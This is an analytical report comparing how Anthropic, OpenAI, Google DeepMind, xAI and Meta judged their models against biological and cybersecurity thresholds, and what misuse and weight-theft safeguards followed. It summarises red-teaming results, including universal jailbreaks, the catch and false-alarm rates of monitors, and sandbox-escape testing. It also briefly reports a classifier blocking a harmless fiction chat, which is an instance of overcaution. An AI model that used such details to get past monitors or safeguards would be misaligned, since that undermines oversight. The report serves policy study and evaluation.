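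This reply is more convincing for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for o3. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower than o3 on the VCT, and outside testers had found its attack plans too broad to follow. OpenAI published no comparable test of attack planning with o3. It described o3 as close to the threshold, which is roughly how Anthropic described Opus 4.

The companies also had some evidence they could not safely publish, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic both kept sensitive details secret. A company may therefore have had good reasons for a verdict that looks weak from outside.

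Secrecy does not explain all the gaps, however. Ho and Berg point out that the companies also left out harmless details, such as the range of possible scores on a test or whether their red-teamers were experts. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company could show the details that really are dangerous to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about whether the testing was sound. An independent check matters because, as Ho and Berg note, a company has an incentive to test too little or to understate its results, since a finding of danger creates extra work and delay.

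A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post defended the companies on different grounds, arguing that a company might reasonably demand very high scores before it worries, because current tests do not require a model to remember and learn over a long period, as real work does. But the commenter could not see why, on that view, Anthropic would worry about Opus 4 and not Sonnet 4. The argument supports clearing all the models of May 2025, or at least treating them alike.

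The last reply is that the disagreement was short. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High eight weeks after Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4, and Google DeepMind added safeguards to Deep Think two weeks after that. By 7 August, when OpenAI released GPT-5, all three companies were taking precautions with their strongest models. If the models were all approaching a similar level of danger, a gap of a few weeks is not surprising, given how differently the companies tested them and how imprecise the tests were.

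By then the companies agreed about their newest models, but OpenAI had not changed its verdict on o3, even though GPT-5 had almost the same biology scores. The agreement also depended on which models each company had released. Google DeepMind's precautions applied to Deep Think, while Gemini 2.5 Pro remained below the CCL. By November, Google DeepMind had cleared Deep Think as well, while OpenAI and Anthropic still treated their strongest models as over the threshold.

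## Did similar designations bring similar safeguards?

By the end of August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all put extra biological safeguards on their strongest models. The first three did so as a precaution, while xAI cited Grok 4's biological knowledge. All four blocked dangerous answers in broadly similar ways, though only Anthropic and OpenAI published much evidence that this worked. They differed more in how well they protected their model weights from theft.

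| Developer and model | Protection against misuse through the product | Protection of the weights against theft |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Classifiers on questions and answers, later review, bug bounty, exemptions for vetted users; detailed test results | Aimed at most non-state attackers; more than 100 new controls |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Two-stage monitoring of all traffic, human review, account bans, vetted access planned; detailed test results | Risk "sufficiently minimized"; no type of attacker named |
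| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Blocking of dangerous answers, later review, account bans; no test results | SL2 on RAND's five-level scale, already in place |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Refusal training, filters for biological and chemical weapons; refusal rates, but no test of the filters | Said to be enough against "a motivated non-state actor"; no evidence given |

### Blocking dangerous answers

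Anthropic relied mainly on classifiers, separate AI models that scan a user's questions and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous information. Slower, more powerful classifiers checked conversations afterwards. Anthropic exempted some vetted organisations whose legitimate work the classifiers would block. It also paid outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field.

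OpenAI's system for ChatGPT agent was similar. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology and passed them to a reasoning model, which decided whether the user could see the answer. OpenAI also had staff and biology experts review suspicious accounts, which it could ban or, in extreme cases, report to the police. Google DeepMind listed similar measures for Deep Think, along with usage limits. xAI's filters covered five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon. Its *Risk Management Framework* (xAI, 2025) allowed exceptions for trusted users and for information that anyone could easily find online.

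The filters did not always cover the same dangers as the designation. Anthropic's threshold included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. xAI filtered for chemical weapons from the start.

### How much evidence did each company publish?

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four managed all eight, and they needed about 50 hours each on average. The challenge used earlier classifiers than those on Opus 4. Anthropic warned that the Opus 4 classifiers might be weaker because they were smaller and had to raise fewer false alarms. In automated tests, though, they blocked 98.3% of a set of known attacks, compared with 93.1%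 for an earlier version.

Anthropic thought that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on no more than 36 to 73 days a year. It considered this acceptable because an attacker would probably need the model's help for weeks or months, and because most jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. Its policy required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic took this to mean putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledged that others might read the requirement more strictly.

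OpenAI published results for each layer of its system. On difficult prompts from specialist red-teamers, the model gave a safe response 88% of the time without the monitors. The first monitor detected 96% of conversations about biology. The second detected 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately hard test, although about a third of its alarms were false.

If the layers failed independently, the model would give an unsafe response to 12% of the difficult prompts and the monitors would miss about 20% of those responses, so about 2.4% of the prompts would produce an unsafe response that reached the user. The real figure could be quite different, because OpenAI tested the layers on different material and a prompt that gets past one layer may be more likely to get past the next.

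OpenAI also had outsiders attack the whole system. Sixteen red-teamers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. In those cases, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided the content was allowed. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks, which OpenAI patched. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three partial weaknesses, but thought the agent resisted biological misuse better than comparable models it had tested. To check its enforcement, OpenAI sent two days of red-team conversations to its reviewers, who banned every red-teamer active in that period.

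Google DeepMind published no figures on how well its safeguards worked. It said that red-teamers continually tested them and that an internal safety case supported them, but outsiders could not see the test results or the safety case.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives refusal results that look excellent. Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful requests, even when users tried to get around its refusals. But those requests covered many kinds of crime, and xAI did not report a separate figure for biology and chemistry, the subjects to which its 1-in-20 limit applied. Grok 4 also went along with 14% of the requests in a test of harmful tasks for AI agents. None of these figures shows how well the biological and chemical filters worked.

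A company that treats its model as possibly dangerous is relying on its safeguards to make the release acceptable. In these two cases, the public had little means of judging whether the safeguards were good enough for that. Publishing less does not prove that a company's safeguards were worse, and Google DeepMind may have had test results as good as OpenAI's.

### What the companies said about theft

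None of these filters would matter to someone who stole the weights. The usual scale for protection against theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation, interviewed 32 experts. It sets out five security levels, each designed to withstand a more capable attacker:

- SL1 stops amateurs.
- SL2 stops most professional hackers who attack opportunistically.
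- SL3 stops cybercrime syndicates and many insiders.
- SL4 stops the routine operations of leading state hackers.
- SL5 might stop a leading state that has made the theft a top priority.

Anthropic's ASL numbers belong to a separate scale. Its ASL-3 security standard was meant to protect against most attackers, including criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers using broad, untargeted methods. It did not cover states that specifically targeted Anthropic, or about ten other groups with similar resources. It also excluded employees who had, or could request, access to systems that handle the weights. Anthropic had widened this exclusion eight days before it released Opus 4.

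Anthropic described many of its new controls. It limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, which makes very large files harder to steal unnoticed. Employees needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval to access the weights. Anthropic had outside experts audit an early design of its ASL-3 controls, but it did not publish an independent finding that the finished system met the standard.

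OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires company-wide practices for High models, such as layered defences, strict access limits and independent audits. The system card for ChatGPT agent lists similar measures. Neither document names the attackers these measures should stop. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already argued in April that nobody could work out a security level from principles like these.

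Google DeepMind made the most modest claim, that its security was in line with SL2. xAI made the strongest claim, that its security was "sufficient to prevent" theft by a motivated non-state actor. Taken literally, this goes further than Anthropic's claim, because xAI made no exception for insiders or exceptionally well-resourced groups. xAI did not describe the measures behind its claim.

### Stein-Perlman's assessment

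Stein-Perlman, who had criticised the companies' capability verdicts in June, turned to their safeguards in August with *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. The companies had previously said their models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities. As the title indicates, they were now saying that the models might have those abilities but that the safeguards made them safe.

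He thought Anthropic, and to a lesser extent OpenAI, had published decent evidence about misuse, though neither had made a complete case. He criticised Google DeepMind for revealing almost nothing and called xAI's claims dubious, partly because Grok 4 did not refuse direct requests about making a nerve agent. He acknowledged that xAI might have chosen narrow filters on purpose.

His view of weight security rests more heavily on his own judgement. He believed SL3 was appropriate for the models of that summer, because criminals might steal the weights and then publish them. By that measure:

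- **Anthropic** would be adequate if its claim was true, but the exclusion of many insiders was dubious.
- **OpenAI** was probably slightly above SL2, which he presented as a guess.
- **Google DeepMind** had credibly reached SL2, but SL2 was not enough.
- **xAI** had made a "very implausible" claim, since even Google did not say it was that secure.

He objected to Anthropic's exclusion because an outside hacker can often take over an employee's account and so gain an insider's access. This is a fair concern, but Anthropic's two-person rule partly addresses it, since a hacker with one stolen account would still need a second person's approval. Google DeepMind did what its framework recommended, and his criticism is that the framework should have recommended more. Google DeepMind's actual security may also have been better than SL2, the level it was prepared to vouch for.

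None of the four companies replied in the comments under the post. According to Fortune (2025), Dan Hendrycks, an xAI safety adviser, had answered earlier criticism of Grok 4's missing safety report by saying that the company had done some safety testing.

Nikki Teran, a biosecurity specialist at the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, was more positive about OpenAI. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, she praised the company's precautionary rating and its openness about testing. She added that the real test would be how quickly OpenAI could detect and stop misuse in practice. She did not discuss theft of the weights, which Stein-Perlman considered the larger problem.

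### Had the safeguards become more alike by 2026?

The companies' accounts of their misuse safeguards became somewhat more alike. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) describes how the company trained its filters on a mix of artificial and real conversations and used Grok to attack those filters. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) has a section on biological and chemical capabilities and safeguards, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon also covers safeguards.

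A company can describe a safeguard in detail and still not always run it. Stein-Perlman warned in 2025 that it was unclear whether some companies applied their protections all the time. Anthropic, which had published the most about its classifiers, left them off for millions of contractor conversations until April 2026.

There is less evidence that weight security became more alike. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, is meant to describe how the company ensures "adequate cybersecurity protection". That phrase alone is no easier to place on RAND's scale than "sufficiently minimized". The companies' plans for stronger models also differed in 2025. According to Stein-Perlman, only Anthropic said it wanted to protect future weights against states, Google DeepMind's plans stopped at SL4, OpenAI had yet to write its next standard,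 and xAI had published no plans. A first draft of detailed requirements for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026.

### What the same verdict cost

No company published the financial cost of its safeguards, but the extra work that came with a designation clearly varied. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the full set of ASL-3 safeguards before release, so the company had to add new security controls as well as classifiers. Its standard called for roughly 5–10% of all employees to work on security or related tasks, and in May 2025 the figure was 5.2%. The classifiers used extra computing power and sometimes blocked harmless conversations. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post said that Claude had cut off a discussion of a fictional galactic empire, apparently because it involved genetically engineered characters.

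OpenAI also took on substantial costs, since it had to monitor all of ChatGPT agent's traffic and pay experts to review accounts. How much it spent on additional weight security is unknown, because it did not distinguish new measures from existing ones. Google DeepMind had to add protections to the product, but it already secured the model's weights at the level its framework recommended. xAI added filters, and its security claim applied to the whole company and did not depend on Grok 4's abilities.

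These differences could affect the verdicts, because a company that still has a hundred controls to add is under more pressure not to find its model dangerous. Anthropic reduced this pressure by starting on its safeguards early.

Uneven security also limits how much the best-protected company can reduce the overall risk of theft. Suppose four companies have equally dangerous models, and the yearly chance of theft is 1% at the best-protected company, 5% at two others and 10% at the fourth. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen in a year is 19.6%. If the best-protected company made theft impossible, that chance would fall only to 18.8%. Halving the risk at the worst-protected company instead would lower the overall chance to 15.1%.

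## Did cybersecurity determinations agree any better?

Cybersecurity determinations agreed in 2025, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind judged all their models to be below their cybersecurity thresholds. The agreement ended in February 2026, when OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below its critical capability level, and Anthropic gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 because its framework had no cybersecurity threshold.

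Cybersecurity is a useful check on the biology results because developers can test cyber capabilities more directly. A company can put a model on a simulated network and see whether it breaks in, but it can't let a model build a biological weapon. If the companies disagreed about biology only because the danger was hard to measure, they should have agreed more closely on cybersecurity.

### Two thresholds and a gap

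OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a High model as one that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It chose one test for each skill. A model must do well on all three to count as High, although OpenAI does not consider that sufficient.

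Google DeepMind's threshold is a CCL called cyber uplift 1. By November 2025, the company defined it as enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". To interpret test results, it studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years and divided each into seven stages. Specialists estimated what each stage had cost and how much of the work AI could foreseeably take over.

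Google DeepMind therefore looks mainly at how much cheaper a model makes an attack, while OpenAI looks at what a model can automate. A model that halved a criminal group's costs but could not finish an attack alone might come closer to Google DeepMind's threshold than to OpenAI's.

Anthropic had no formal cybersecurity threshold to compare with these. In its system card for Opus 4.6, it stated that its policy set none at any AI Safety Level because it had judged that cyber abilities needed "ongoing assessment" instead. It did describe two dangers it was watching for: that unsophisticated criminals could attack on a larger scale, and that poorly resourced states could operate like the most advanced hacking groups. But its policy did not specify how capable a model would have to be in either respect before Anthropic had to act.

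Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised it three times by the end of May. None of the changes it lists for those versions adds a cybersecurity threshold.

| Model | Date | Verdict in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Alert reached, CCL not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Alert reached, CCL not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Alert reached, CCL not reached |
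| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 18 November 2025 | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | Treated as High |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | No threshold to apply |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Alert reached, CCL not reached |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | No threshold to apply, but no general release |

### How Google DeepMind kept its models below the CCL

Google DeepMind publicly flagged a cybersecurity concern about eight months before OpenAI first treated a model as High. Google DeepMind's alerts did not contradict OpenAI's 2025 verdicts, since an alert means only that a model may be getting close to a CCL.

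The alerts depended on 12 hard challenges at the level of an experienced professional. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of them and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Google DeepMind had expected this set to become too easy, so it had commissioned 13 harder challenges that simulate complete attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of these from start to finish, and the company said this confirmed that the model was below the CCL.

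This is a reasonable way to rule out a danger, provided the new challenges are no harder than the attacks the CCL is meant to cover. Otherwise, a model could fail all 13 and still make real attacks much cheaper. Google DeepMind called the results preliminary. It did not publish the challenges or say how many a model would have to solve to reach the CCL.

Google DeepMind published even less about its next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model was better at cybersecurity tasks than Gemini 3 Pro but still did not give enough uplift to reach the CCL. The card contains no cybersecurity scores. It reports that the model's Deep Think mode did considerably worse once testers accounted for its running costs, and showed no sign of greater ability even with a lot of computing power.

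### Why OpenAI changed its verdict

In November 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long programming tasks, to be below its High threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) cites the model's inconsistency as a main reason, since even occasional mistakes could spoil a large operation. The company expected its models to cross the threshold "in the near future". It had written the same about biology when it judged o3 to be below High in that area.

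OpenAI was by then treating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as High in biology, but not in cybersecurity, without having shown that it was over the biology threshold. OpenAI had a better reason than usual for the difference, because it had named tests that a High model must pass in cybersecurity, and this model had not passed them all. It had no equivalent way to rule out the danger in biology.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High, but it could no longer rule this out, so it treated the model as High as a precaution. It later applied the same rule to Astra.

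The rule is clear, but it is harder to see how much the models had changed. The previous model in the line, GPT-5.2-Codex, had stayed below High because it was not consistent enough. The three tests compare the two models as follows:

- **Hacking puzzles:** the two models did equally well.
- **CVE-Bench**, on finding and exploiting flaws in web applications: GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%.
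- **Cyber Range**, OpenAI's set of simulated network attacks: GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8.

OpenAI uses CVE-Bench to measure consistency. It ran 34 challenges three times each, so a gap of three percentage points is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. The improvement on Cyber Range was much larger, but a model passed a scenario there if it succeeded once in 16 attempts, so a pass does not show that the model was consistent. OpenAI did not publish the pass mark for any of the three tests.

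Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, did not find a clear improvement. It gave GPT-5.3-Codex three groups of challenges and compared it with two models that OpenAI had not treated as High:

| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 86% | 68% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 72% | 75% | 80% |
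| Avoiding detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking, OpenAI's general reasoning model, did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in every group. Irregular ran the older models with different supporting software, which may partly explain this result. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every challenge in another Irregular test, which covered long, multi-stage attacks.

That last result resembles Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0 out of 13. Google DeepMind treated failure on realistic, complete attacks as evidence that its model was below the threshold. If OpenAI had used Irregular's multi-stage test instead of Cyber Range, GPT-5.3-Codex would have failed one of the three required tests, and OpenAI could have judged it to be below its own threshold. This shows that a company's choice of test can decide the verdict, but not that the models were equally capable, since the two sets of challenges may differ in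 difficulty.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in the same month that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Both companies tested for similar skills, but their system cards have no named cybersecurity test in common.

| | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles | OpenAI's selection of professional-level puzzles: level with GPT-5.2-Codex | Cybench: 93% on one attempt, about 100% in 30 |
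| Flaws in real software | CVE-Bench: 90% | CyberGym: 66% |
| Simulated networks | Cyber Range: 12 of 15 | Anthropic's own challenges: 5 of 5 |
| Verdict | Treated as High | None |
| Cyber safeguards | Required by the framework | Added by choice |

The scores for finding flaws, 90% on CVE-Bench and 66% on CyberGym, do not show which model is better because the tasks are different. In CVE-Bench, OpenAI gave the model a general description of its task and no access to the application's source code. In CyberGym, the model has to reproduce a known flaw in an open-source program from a description of the weakness.

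The companies also count success differently. OpenAI counts a puzzle as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. Anthropic's score of about 100% is based on 30 attempts, and Google DeepMind allows up to 200 attempts at some challenges. A model with a 5% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt would have a 46% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts, a 79% chance in 30, and a nearly 100% chance in 200.

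The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both models and used each to find previously unknown flaws in real software. The center could have compared them directly, but neither system card includes the center's test scores.

General programming tests offer an indirect comparison. Anthropic reported 80.8% for Opus 4.6 on a standard test of software repairs and 80.0% for GPT-5.2. On a command-line test, Opus 4.6 scored 65.4%, while GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% with the same supporting software and 64.7% with OpenAI's own. Opus 4.6 therefore did at least as well on these tests as two models that OpenAI kept below High. But the tests measure programming, which is a different skill from attacking networks.

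Anthropic's own account suggests greater concern. Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, so the company could no longer use them to track progress. In internal testing, the model also showed signs of abilities that Anthropic had not expected until later, though it failed many of the hardest tasks. If Anthropic had adopted OpenAI's threshold and the rule of taking precautions unless it could exclude the danger, it would have struggled to clear Opus 4.6 on this evidence.

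### What each verdict required

Because of the High rating, OpenAI had to show that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The company trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations in two stages as it had with ChatGPT agent, and tracked suspicious accounts. People who often used the riskier abilities had to verify their identity. Other logged-in users had those abilities by default, because security staff need many of the same techniques as attackers.

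These safeguards had known weaknesses at launch. In a deliberately hard test, the second monitor caught 89% of the model's dangerous responses, and about three-quarters of its alarms were false. Red-teamers found six universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours, which worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI decided not to delay the release over the red-teamers' jailbreaks and planned to fix them later. It argued that attackers who got past one layer would still face account monitoring and bans.

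The wording of OpenAI's framework could suggest that any model rated High in cybersecurity needed safeguards even for use inside the company. In the system card, OpenAI also wrote that it had meant to require these safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. This interpretation was at issue in a later complaint that OpenAI had broken its own framework.

Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4.6 as well, including faster detection of misuse, and warned that it might block malicious traffic in real time. Users of the two models may not have noticed much difference. But Anthropic had no written standard for how effective its cybersecurity safeguards had to be, and it could have weakened them without changing any verdict on the model.

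### Why did Anthropic hold back Claude Mythos Preview?

Two months later, Anthropic placed a much stricter limit on Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 but let only selected partners use it, to find and fix flaws in important software through a programme called Project Glasswing.

Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6 in the same set of results, and solved every Cybench puzzle on every attempt. Anthropic also tested whether models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had earlier succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded reliably under test conditions that left out some of the browser's defences.

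Outside testers found that the model was the first to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. They concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business networks on its own. But it could not complete a simulation involving industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (an isolated computer for testing).

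These abilities were the main reason for the restricted release, but no capability threshold required it. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, it had assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It covered cybersecurity in a separate chapter, outside the policy assessment. Five days earlier, Anthropic had amended the policy to clarify that it could pause development or take other measures even when the policy did not require them.

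*Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took the footnote to mean that the policy had failed to restrict a dangerous release. A commenter called this too pessimistic and suggested Anthropic was responding to a specific threat rather than to a model that had become too powerful in general. On either reading, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview by a separate decision.

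That decision was more cautious than anything OpenAI's threshold had required for GPT-5.3-Codex, although the comparison is unfair to OpenAI because Mythos Preview was probably the more capable model. A company can act quickly like this when its written policy has a gap, but outsiders can't tell in advance when it will do so again or what would justify lifting the restriction.

When Anthropic released a later model to the public as Claude Fable 5, the added safeguards blocked high-risk work in cybersecurity as well as biology.

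### Is the disagreement peculiar to biology?

The companies could watch their models attempt cyberattacks, which they could not do with biological weapons, but their cybersecurity verdicts were still not comparable. This suggests that observing a capability directly is not enough to make verdicts comparable. Each company had chosen its own tests and decided for itself how to interpret the scores.

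No company was stricter throughout. Anthropic was the first to take precautions under a biological threshold, but it had no cybersecurity threshold when OpenAI made its first High rating in that field. Google DeepMind raised the earliest cybersecurity alert, then judged every model through Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below the CCL. A general difference in caution between the companies would not produce this pattern.

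Differences between the models could explain part of the disagreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have been weaker than GPT-5.3-Codex at cyberattacks, and there is no good way to check without a shared test. But capability cannot explain why Opus 4.6 received no verdict, because Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattack capability.

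## Can a developer avoid a duty that a rival's framework would impose?

A developer can avoid such a duty by wording its threshold narrowly, measuring its model against a more convenient baseline, leaving the verdict open, pointing to a rival's weaker safeguards, rewriting its policy or having no threshold at all. Most of these methods are easier to find in the companies' documents than in their conduct. Rewriting the policy is the one that leading developers have clearly used, though they have also put safeguards on models that they could probably have cleared without them.

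### Wording: Meta and "uniquely enable"

Meta's first safety framework (2025) reserved its top level, Critical, for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios, such as an automated break-in at a fully patched corporate network, and whose risk the company could not reduce. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), quotes Meta's definition of "uniquely enable", which is that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

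Read literally, this makes the verdict depend on what rivals have released. Suppose the invented companies Alder and Birch again have identical models that would each let a criminal carry out the break-in. Alder releases first, and its model is Critical because it uniquely enables the attack. When Birch releases its model, the attack is already possible without it, so Birch's model is not Critical. Alder could then argue that its own model is no longer Critical either.

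Meta also had a level below, High, for models that gave "significant uplift" towards a scenario but did not enable one. Meta would not release a High model until it had reduced the risk to moderate. Birch's model enables a scenario, though not uniquely, so strictly it fits neither level's definition. Meta would presumably have called it High, which would have blocked its release but not its further development. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test, and they give no example of a model that Meta cleared by pointing to a rival's.

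Meta announced a replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. The new threshold is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. More than one model can do that, so a rival's release no longer keeps Meta's model below the threshold. "Uniquely enable" is now only one of two ways to reach Critical.

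The new framework also classes High models as deployable with safeguards, where the old table had "Do not release". The change is smaller than the wording suggests, because the old framework also required Meta to bring High models down to moderate risk. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) records that the model reached High before safeguards. Meta released it under the new rule in July, after concluding that its safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower.

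### Baseline: better than what?

Uplift is measured against a baseline, so a developer can shrink it by choosing a stronger one. Suppose novices score 63 points on a planning task with a new model, 50 with a rival's model, and 25 with only a search engine. The new model's uplift is then 38 points over the search engine but 13 over the rival's model.

- Against the search engine: 63 ÷ 25 ≈ 2.5
- Against the rival's model: 63 ÷ 50 = 1.26

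If two developers test the same model with the same people on the same task, and both act at an uplift of 2, the one that compares the model with a search engine has to add safeguards, while the one that compares it with the rival's model does not.

Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* distinguishes fixed baselines, which a developer ties to one date, from marginal ones, which move as the tools available to everyone improve. The leading developers mostly use fixed baselines for their biological thresholds:

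| Developer | Baseline | Does a rival's release change it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021 | No |
| Anthropic | The world of 2023, including that year's best AI models | No |
| Google DeepMind, from September 2025 | A world without generative AI | No |
| Meta, 2025 | Existing tools and resources | Yes, on the Forum's reading |
| Meta, from April 2026 | Existing tools, without general-purpose AI | No |
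| Microsoft | Tools and information now available, including open-weight models | Yes |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Possibly |

Moving baselines allow what the Forum calls "risk creep". If the starting score is again 25 points and four successive models each score 1.26 times as high as the one before, they score 31.5, 39.7, 50 and 63. Each model's uplift over its predecessor is well below 2, but the last model scores 2.5 times the starting score.

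A fixed baseline avoids this but becomes outdated. By 2026 an attacker could choose among many models far better than those of 2023, so a developer with a 2023 baseline may have to guard against help that anyone can get elsewhere. The Forum adds that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, which a permanently fixed baseline would not reflect.

In the main biological determinations of 2025, leading developers did not avoid a threshold by comparing a model only with others already available. Anthropic's control group had only basic internet resources, and Google DeepMind compared Gemini 3 Pro's answers with answers prepared using only the internet. OpenAI asked what gpt-oss would add to existing open-weight models, but it also judged the model against its ordinary threshold.

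However, OpenAI's framework allows rivals' models to influence a later decision. Once a model is classified as High, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI tells the group to consider, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments" by other companies. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because a rival's model had already raised the overall risk. None of the strict conditions in OpenAI's formal competitor clause applies to this ordinary judgement.

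### Delay: leaving the verdict open

A developer that does not finish its assessment never has to announce that a model is over the threshold. OpenAI's framework sets no deadline for the "deep dive" research that its Safety Advisory Group can order before giving a verdict. Google DeepMind sold Deep Think for months before announcing a conclusion.

Whether a developer can avoid a duty by delaying its verdict depends on how it treats the model in the meantime. Under its 2025 rule, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards while the question was open, so it could not avoid them by delaying. Google DeepMind also added safeguards to Deep Think while it investigated. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even before a formal verdict, but this does not guarantee that they will be in place at release.

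A company that adds safeguards only after a confirmed finding of high risk could avoid them indefinitely, even while testing in good faith, because the evidence can remain inconclusive. In explaining its 2026 policy, Anthropic wrote that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that passing them does not show that the risk is high. It supported a large laboratory trial to resolve the question, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are out before they finish. If a trial takes nine months and a company releases a new model every three, the company will have released three more models by the time the trial ends.

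### Having no threshold

A developer can most simply avoid crossing a threshold by not setting one. METR lists twelve developers with safety policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations in October 2025 because they included Shanghai AI Lab. In early 2026, Williams and Freund still counted twelve companies in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

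Neither list includes DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI, the Chinese companies behind the open-weight models that OpenAI compared with gpt-oss. OpenAI judged gpt-oss against its own threshold before release, but the three Chinese companies had no published threshold to apply. They may test their models privately and may have legal duties, but outsiders have no stated standard to hold them to.

A company can have a framework that sets no threshold for a particular danger. Three of the twelve frameworks METR reviewed contain no capability thresholds, and Anthropic had none for cybersecurity when it released Claude Opus 4.6.

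One developer's lack of a threshold can also weaken other developers' duties. If a company publishes the weights of a strong model without safeguards, Microsoft can count that model among the tools already available, which lowers the measured uplift of Microsoft's next model. A developer whose framework has a competitor clause could cite the same release to justify weaker safeguards.

### What the competitor clauses allow

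At least six of the thirteen organisations in the GovAI brief refer to rivals' models in their frameworks. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta do so indirectly, through their baselines or definitions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described when a rival's conduct might change their own safeguards.

In 2023, Anthropic's clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and required consultation with governments. From October 2024, a broader clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

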